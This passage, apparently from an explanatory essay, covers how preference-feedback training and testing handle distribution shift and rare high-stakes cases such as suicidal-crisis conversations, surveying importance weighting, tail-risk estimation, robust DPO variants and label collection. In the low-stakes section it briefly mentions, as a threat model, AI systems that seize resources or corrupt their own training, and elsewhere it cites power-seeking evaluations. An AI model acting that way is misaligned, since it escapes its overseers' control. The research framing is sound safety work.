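The opposite problem arises if the developer has only 10 crisis comparisons among the 100,000. Crises are ten times rarer in the feedback than in deployment, so each crisis comparison gets a weight of 10, or 10,000 after multiplying by 1,000 for the higher stakes. These ten comparisons carry half of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to 40.

If clinicians agree on about three quarters of labels, another clinician would dispute two or three of those ten, and each of the ten carries 5% of the total training weight. The reward model might also learn accidental features of the ten conversations, such as the length of the better answers. Clipping the weights at 100 would reduce the noise, but it would cut the crisis conversations' share of the total weight from half to 1%.

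The only good solution is to collect more crisis comparisons. With 10,000 of them, and crisis errors counted as seriously as before, crises still have half the weight, but the effective sample size is about 36,000. It therefore makes sense to oversample rare cases when collecting feedback, even if the developer intends to weight it afterwards.

### Measuring a rate and choosing what to learn

Engineers who estimate the rate of rare failures deliberately oversample the situations that cause them, then give the results less weight to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the developer tests the model on 10,000 crisis prompts and it fails on 500. If crises make up 0.1% of deployment, this implies 5 failures per 100,000 prompts, with a standard error of about 0.2. A random sample of 100,000 deployment prompts would also contain about 5 such failures, but it would take ten times as many tests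 and have a standard error of 2.2, about ten times as large.

The small weights are correct for estimating how often the model fails, but wrong for training it unless the loss also accounts for how serious each failure is. Each of the 500 failures is a useful training example, and weights of 0.01 would give them the combined influence of only five.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, separate the two uses. They tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. The finished humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a network to learn what made it fall. So they trained a network on failures from earlier, weaker versions of each agent to predict the probability $f(x)$ of failure from the starting conditions $x$.

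To search for failures, they ran the agent from the starting conditions $x$ with the highest predicted risk $f(x)$. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions at random, kept each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and weighted each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as $f(x)$ is never zero where a failure is possible.

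| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. Searching takes much less testing than estimating because it only has to find one failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. If the network underrates the risk of some kind of failure, the estimated rate will often be too low. The search doesn't use weights, and Uesato and colleagues suggest adding the failures it finds to the agent's training.

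*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep these ratios from becoming extreme, they can have the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

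Their results also show how much testing one response per prompt can miss. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, and gave at least one to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The method requires an accurate automated judge and access to the model's parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the unsafe version of the model by sampling from the original and devoting more of the sampling to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

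### What a test without failures can rule out

If failures occur at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A test with no failures is therefore compatible with any rate up to about $3/n$ (the rule of three). Sheahan and Carroll used the same calculation for their 100,000 public conversations. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would mean 75,000 failures a day.

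The upper limit on the failure rate is much looser for a rare group. A random sample of 100,000 deployment prompts contains only about 100 crises, so even if the model handles all of them well, its failure rate in crises could still be 3%. Testing 10,000 crisis prompts without a failure would lower that limit to 0.03%. Deployment Simulation samples ordinary traffic, so it has the same limitation, and Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for tail risks.

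For some failures, no realistic number of random tests is enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that judges that one crash would cancel out the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show that its cars are worth deploying.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

A prompt that got a safe response might have got a harmful one on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this probability to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores

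$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with scores above $\psi$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

In effect, the method assumes that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to about 2.0, so the method forecasts a probability of 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

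Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

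The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores represent the extreme cases. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds, because a sample of 1,000 deployment prompts contains about one crisis. Most of the ten highest scores would come from ordinary prompts, so the line would mostly describe the riskiest ordinary prompts.

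Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, proved that the forecast is lower when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment. They also forecast the highest probability that a response to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. To reduce such errors, they fine-tuned the model so that its riskiest prompts followed the forecast's line more closely. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they kept changes to the model as small as possible.

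A developer who knows that crisis prompts are a separate group can sample them and make a forecast for them alone. This does not help with kinds of prompts that nobody has thought of.

### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour counts over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total damage becomes large.

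Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can matter, $k$ the number of decisions made before new data can affect the model, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal for the low-stakes case is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned model, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

The loss per decision then shrinks like $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. If the worst error becomes 1,000 times as harmful, it takes a million times as many decisions to bring the loss per decision down to the same level.

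Weighting by frequency suits low-stakes decisions, where the average matters most and frequent retraining can correct a poor forecast of deployment. In a crisis, retraining comes too late for the person who received the bad response. If a correction takes a week, then at the rates above, about nine million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent will arrive before it is made.

Christiano is concerned with larger catastrophes, such as AI systems that seize resources or corrupt their own training. By that standard, one conversation may be low-stakes for society even if the user's life depends on it. Christiano also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. He proposes treating low stakes and catastrophes as separate problems and acknowledges that the problem of catastrophes is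 harder to define.

### Cost weights, minimum shares and separate constraints

Multiplying each case's weight by the harm an error would cause keeps everything in one average, so the method is easy to add to existing training. The weights still depend on the estimated frequency of crises, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer can avoid this dependence by guaranteeing crises a minimum share of the total training weight. The table shows the share that crises receive in the original example if the estimate is right and if it is ten times too low.

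| Scheme | Estimated frequency 0.1% | Estimated frequency 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Frequency times a cost of 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Minimum share of 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No weights | 10% | 10% |

A minimum share still implies a judgment about how much worse a crisis error is than an ordinary one. If crises make up 0.1% of deployment, a share of 10% weights a crisis error 111 times as heavily as an ordinary one, and a share of 5% weights it 53 times as heavily. People may still find it easier to agree on a share than on how much worse a suicide is than an ordinary error. The developer has to identify the critical groups in advance, and there is room for only a few, because ten groups with 10% each would leave nothing for ordinary use. A minimum share controls how much influence the crisis comparisons have, but it doesn't guarantee that the model handles crises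 well. Worst-group training instead adjusts the weights according to how badly the model is doing on each group.

Separate constraints set a limit on harm instead of a price. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, it maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$. In practice, training maximises

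$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

and adjusts $\lambda$, the price of harm, as it goes. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm, and the algorithm works out the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness.

A limit on the average cost has the same weakness as an average loss. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem safety compensation. In the paper's example, a positive cost means that a response is unsafe. The model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. The problem is worse when crises are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a crisis, and responses have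 a cost of 10 in crises and −0.1 otherwise, the average is about −0.09, which satisfies the limit even though the model fails in every crisis.

They solve this by penalising $\max(c, 0)$ instead of $c$, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. They tried both versions on a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Limiting the average cost made the model no safer, but the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. The penalty is still averaged over prompts, however, so a failure that affects only 0.1% of them adds little to it unless $\lambda$ becomes very large. The prompts used in this stage of training must therefore also include more crises than deployment does.

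Other successors to Safe RLHF address uncertainty about whether the model meets the limit. One of them, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Such a guarantee protects people in crisis only if the developer applies it to crisis prompts separately.

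A developer can also set a limit on the crisis failure rate and refuse to release a model that exceeds it. By the rule of three, about 300 representative crisis prompts without a failure would support a limit of 1%. The developer doesn't need to estimate how common crises are or put a number on the harm an error causes. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, alongside its existing tests for suicide and self-harm.

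## What can be done without any sample from the future?

Importance weighting requires some estimate of what people will ask or prefer after release. A developer without one can rely on the newest feedback, train for the worst case within a range of possible futures, or plan to collect new labels during deployment.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

Recency weighting assumes that next month will resemble last month more than it resembles last year. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this assumption into a method called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It multiplies the DPO loss on a comparison from time step $t$ by

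$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below one. With 100 past steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those from step 81 a weight of 0.38, and the oldest a weight of 0.006. The effective sample size is about 38% of the data.

Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences by labelling 10,000 comparisons with one reward model before a chosen step and another from then on. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these labels and tested it on labels from the new reward model. When the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the training labels are from the new reward model, so ordinary DPO mostly fits the old one's preferences. NS-DPO's discount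 on older labels raises the new reward model's share of the weight to about 65%.

Another experiment simulated gradual change by moving the answers to opinion questions from typical American responses toward German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for DPO. Adding the date of each comparison to the prompt made little difference. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

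The discount factor has to suit the speed of change. Suppose a developer collects 100 judgements a week on one kind of prompt, and the share of people who prefer the longer answer drifts by 0.1 percentage points a week.

| Weekly discount | Average age of the labels | Effective number of labels | Error from outdated labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 weeks | 3,900 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
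| 0.80 | 4 weeks | 900 | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

The faster discount is slightly better here, with a typical total error of 1.7 points against 2.1 for the slower one. If preferences drifted a fifth as fast, the slower one would be better, at 0.9 points against 1.7. Son and colleagues give a theoretical formula for the best discount, but it requires an upper limit on how much preferences have changed. In one set of experiments they calculated $\gamma$ from the exact step at which the labels changed, which a developer would not know.

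All of these tests used labels from the end of the simulated period and assumed a constant mix of prompts. Recent data can mislead when either condition fails. If schoolwork falls from 20% of prompts to 10% for a three-week winter break, a weekly discount factor of 0.7 gives schoolwork only 13% of the total weight just as the students return. Discounting also reduces the weight of old comparisons on topics where people's judgements haven't changed. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a two-year-old comparison about a suicidal user keeps only 8% of its weight, although it is probably as valid as ever and the developer may have few others like it.

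A difference between old and new labels may also be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that moral judgements collected in a single session may capture preferences that are unstable over time. Asking the same people again would help to separate a lasting change from a passing one, but most preference datasets contain no repeated judgements.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the forecast with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that the developer considers possible. Training becomes a game against an imagined opponent, who picks the distribution in the set on which the current model does worst:

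$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

If the real deployment distribution is in the set, the model's deployment loss can't exceed its highest loss on any distribution in the set. If the set contains only one forecast, the method is ordinary importance weighting toward that forecast. If the set allows any weighting of the feedback, the method trains on whichever comparison has the highest loss.

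The usual choice is every distribution within a KL divergence of $\rho$ from the feedback. With $n$ comparisons, each with probability $1/n$ in the feedback, the opponent chooses probabilities $p_i$ to maximise $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$, subject to $\sum_i p_i \log(n p_i) \le \rho$ and $\sum_i p_i = 1$. Attaching a multiplier $\tau$ to the divergence limit and $\mu$ to the sum, then setting the derivative to zero, gives

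$$\ell_i - \tau\big(\log(n p_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i = n p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The opponent's weights are therefore exponential in the loss. A wider set means a smaller $\tau$ and more extreme weights.

Weighting each comparison in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$ raises the weight of wrong labels as well as hard cases. The loss on a comparison is $-\log s$, where $s$ is the probability the reward model assigns to the recorded judgement, so the weight is proportional to $s^{-1/\tau}$. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, the reward model is 95% confident in the right answer everywhere, and $\tau = 1$. Each wrong label then gets 19 times the weight of a right one, and the wrong labels together account for half of the total weight.

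The reward model can lower the worst-case loss only by becoming less confident, and in this example it settles at 81%. More generally, with unlimited data and a fixed $\tau$, a reward model flexible enough to match the votes on every pair learns the true rewards multiplied by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, so it ranks responses the same way it would without robust training. Like ordinary importance weighting, robust training changes the ranking only if the model can't fit all the votes at once or has too little data.

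### Worst-group training

The developer can make the set more specific by dividing the feedback into groups and letting the opponent choose only how common each group is. If $\omega_g$ is the share of group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\omega} \; \sum_g \omega_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

If the opponent can choose any group shares, it puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Ramesh and colleagues applied this idea to DPO in 2024, using a separate preference dataset for each group.

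In the earlier example, 70% of chat users and 30% of coders prefer the longer answer, and a crude reward model uses only length. Worst-group training makes it predict 50% for both groups, for a loss of 0.693 under any mix of chat and coding. Weighting for a deployment with 60% coding gives a slightly lower loss of 0.690 if the forecast is right, but 0.709 if coding turns out to be 30%. Worst-group training avoids that risk, but the model learns nothing about length. If the reward model also receives the prompt type, it can minimise each group's loss separately, and worst-group training has no further benefit.

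The method requires knowing which group each comparison belongs to, and it does not protect groups that nobody has listed. It can also put most of the weight on a group whose loss cannot be reduced. If people split evenly over which of two poems is better, no model can get the loss on poems below 0.693, so poems may keep most of the weight while correctable errors in other groups get little. In large networks, the changing weights can also lose their effect if training continues for long enough.

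Prompts and judgements within each group may change as well as the groups' shares, so *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds separate limits on how far each may shift. It holds the response distribution fixed and so does not cover response shift. Robustness to a rare group still depends on having enough feedback from it, because the bound on the parameter error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

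### Robust versions of DPO

Xu and colleagues developed two versions of DPO that need no groups. Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) uses the exponential weights derived above. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. This lets the opponent shift probability to examples that resemble the feedback but aren't in it, which reweighting can't do. In practice, WDPO adds to the DPO loss a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the examples.

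In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model learned from preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, and the test preferences moved gradually toward anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences and got worse as they moved away, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In the second experiment, one-billion-parameter Llama models learned from pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were absent from training.

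The third experiment trained Llama models of three sizes on preferences from a reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks. The table gives scores for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MUSR).

| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO, stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1B | KLDPO ($\tau = 0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
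| 1B | WDPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3B | KLDPO ($\tau = 0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3B | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8B | KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's large gains in instruction following may not come from robustness to a shift. At $\tau = 0.005$, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight, so training concentrates on very few comparisons. Learning from so few may change the model less than DPO does, and so preserve more of its original abilities. Comparing the scores with the starting models' scores would test this, but the main results don't include the latter.

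Xu and colleagues proved that the parameter error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, a weaker guarantee than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, later proved the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for both methods under similar assumptions.

### Did the test shifts lie inside the chosen sets?

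The guarantee covers only distributions inside the set, and these experiments don't establish whether the test distributions were inside it. Xu and colleagues report the settings that control robustness ($\tau$ for KLDPO and the penalty strength for WDPO) but don't compare them with a measured distance between the training and test distributions.

For a judgement shift, the required distance is easy to calculate. If 90% of annotators prefer response A but only 30% of users will, the KL divergence on that pair is

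$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

If a tenth of the pairs shift like this and the rest stay the same, a radius of about 0.1 nats is enough to include the resulting distribution. But the set also contains every other distribution within that radius, and the worst one for the model may look nothing like the real change.

If every annotator preferred A, a future in which some users prefer B is at infinite KL divergence from the training distribution, so no KL set of any finite size contains it. The benchmark experiment had this problem because, for each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response always beat its lowest-scoring one, which left no opposing votes to reweight. The benchmarks also have no preference judgements, so their distance from the training distribution isn't defined. Good benchmark scores are evidence of general ability,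 but not of the worst-case guarantee.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the kind of set, as well as its size, determines which shifts the method protects against. The developer has to decide which changes are plausible, which is itself a forecast, though a much vaguer one than a density ratio requires.

### Reducing the excessive caution

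Several later methods try to keep robust training from fixating on wrong labels and hopeless cases. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, propose DoRA, which first trains classifiers to recognise responses like those people preferred. The classifiers' outputs give each example a relevance score $\tilde h(z)$, and training minimises

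$$\lambda \log \frac1n \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\tilde h(z_i)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)}{\lambda}\right)$$

A suspicious example with a loss of 3 and a relevance of 0.2 then counts as though its loss were only 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two components separately on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three training losses that handle several responses at once. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response to the dataset's.

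| Training loss and task | Ordinary | Robust only | Relevance only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

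Robust training alone was worse than ordinary training in three of the six cases, twice by more than 12 points. The combination was better than ordinary training in five. With ordinary pairs of responses, the gain over DPO was 0.6 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

DoRA trains its classifiers on responses already marked as preferred, so it corrects a mismatch between synthetic and preferred responses within existing data but doesn't solve the problem of an unknown future. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses came from several sources, DoRA slightly lowered DPO's score.

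Ordinary DRO gives heavy weight to cases in which every response is bad, even though no policy could do better on them. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead have the opponent maximise regret, the amount by which the policy's reward falls short of the reward of the best policy for that case.

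Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and the errors in these scores may total up to 1.5. Standard DRO maximises the worst-case reward, and the worst case lowers the reward of whichever response the policy uses most. It therefore gives each response a probability of 50%, ignoring their ranking. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 83%, so the policy still hedges but makes use of the scores.

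In an experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, a separate gold reward model scored the trained policies. The best improvement over the starting model, averaged over five seeds, was 1.43 points with the regret method. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and standard DRO reached 0.79. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, so implementation details mattered about as much as the change of objective.

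This experiment tested errors in the reward model and used the same prompt distribution for training and evaluation. Wang and colleagues also set the size of the permitted errors by comparing the reward model with a stronger one on a small sample. A developer with no reliable judge of future responses would have to guess that size.

### When new labels are cheaper

New labels avoid most of these problems if the developer can get them on the right prompts. As shown in the section on variance, $n$ weighted labels are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$ labels from the deployment distribution. A developer buying labels should therefore prefer ones that match deployment unless they cost more than $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$ times as much. That limit is twice the price in the chat and coding example, and 5.3 times the price for the two groups that provided 95% and 5% of the feedback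 but will each make up half of deployment.

If the developer has already paid for the labels, weighting them is worthwhile when estimating the weights costs less than buying $n/\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$ fresh labels. At two dollars a label, 100,000 old labels with a mean squared weight of 2 are worth $100,000. If the weights are log-normal and the shift is three nats, the mean squared weight is about 400 and the same labels are worth about $500.

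Old and new labels also work well together, and it is better to fill gaps than to copy the deployment mix. Starting with 10,000 labels from the 95% and 5% groups, a developer could add 1,000 more in several ways:

| Source of the extra 1,000 labels | Effective sample size after weighting |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 |
| Original feedback mix | 2,090 |
| Deployment mix | 3,640 |
| Rare group only | 5,180 |

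The rule undervalues fresh labels because they reflect people's current judgements and can cover prompts that the old feedback lacks. But before release, the developer can collect them only on prompts chosen to match a forecast of deployment. A wrong forecast does less damage here than it does to weights. For example, if the developer collects extra labels on coding prompts and coding turns out to be rarer than expected, those labels are still valid.

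### Deciding what to label

A developer who is unsure of the future mix should spread the labels more evenly than any single forecast suggests. In a reward model with a separate parameter for each group of prompts, the excess loss in Ge and colleagues' theorem is proportional to $\sum_g p_g/s_g$, where $p_g$ is a group's share of deployment and $s_g$ is its share of the labels. This sum is smallest when $s_g$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_g}$, if labels from every group are equally informative.

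For a deployment with 40% chat and 60% coding, the best split of labels is 45% and 55%, close to the deployment mix. If crises make up 0.1% of deployment, they should get 3% of the labels, which nearly halves the excess loss compared with a sample that matches the deployment mix. If an error in a crisis is also 1,000 times as harmful as an error elsewhere, crises should get half the labels. Because of the square root, a tenfold error in the estimated frequency of a rare group changes its recommended share by a factor of about three at most.

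Active collection goes further and chooses the individual comparisons that should improve the reward model the most. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a judgement is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, so a comparison at 50% is about five times as informative as a similar one at 95%. Choosing by uncertainty alone has the same weakness as worst-case training, because pairs on which people split evenly will always look uncertain. It also misses prompts on which the reward model is confident but wrong.

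The responses matter as well as the prompts. Developers often generate $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs. In a simplified version where the rejected response is drawn independently, the gap between the learned rewards of responses $y$ and $y'$ is roughly

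$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of generated responses that are no better than $y$. The gap grows when more of the generated responses fall between $y$ and $y'$ in quality. A developer who knows which distinctions will matter after release should therefore generate many responses of intermediate quality between them.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often responses of different quality appeared in the data. For safety, where the important distinction is harmful versus acceptable, adding lower-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. For school mathematics, removing medium-scoring responses helped. They attribute this to the model's typical responses already scoring about as high as the correct answers in the test. That is plausible, but a developer would need to know the scores of the test responses to predict this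 effect.

They also found that 2,048 labels with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with two. The first option uses a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses, and it suits an automated judge better than people. Pukdee and colleagues state that finding the best of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 labels would require about 31,000 human judgements, against 8,192 for the other option.

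### Collecting labels during deployment

Once a model is in use, a random sample of its conversations comes from the current deployment distribution, so labels on that sample need no weights to represent current use. Regular sampling also shows how fast use is changing, which helps the developer decide how quickly to discount older labels. A developer who collects more labels each week can discount older ones faster without making the estimates too noisy.

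Collecting extra information while preferences are changing can help. In a simulation in *PEARL* (2026), 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. A method that explored more during the change overtook a greedy one in the fourth round, and by the tenth its average reward was 3.6 points higher. The advantage depended on preferences settling afterwards. In a real product, exploration also gives some users responses that the developer expects to be worse.

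Fresh labels, like other short-term feedback, may mislead when the consequences of the advice appear later, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes. The developer can ask for feedback again after several months, but by then the model has probably changed.

Random sampling is also slow to find rare failures. Suppose a new model fails seriously once in a million messages, and the developer labels 10,000 random messages a week. The first failure will appear among the labels after about 100 weeks on average. At 2.5 billion messages a day, about 1.75 million failures will have happened by then. User reports and automated searches can find some failures much sooner, but only after they have occurred.

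Without a sample from the future, the developer can only label situations that someone has imagined or that a search has produced in a simulation. For an agent that works unprompted in people's inboxes, the developer could build test inboxes and have people judge what the agent does in them. Recency weights and KL-based robust training cannot supply the missing cases, because both only reweight existing comparisons. Wasserstein methods also cover examples close to those collected, but a failure in an entirely new kind of task may not be close to any of them.
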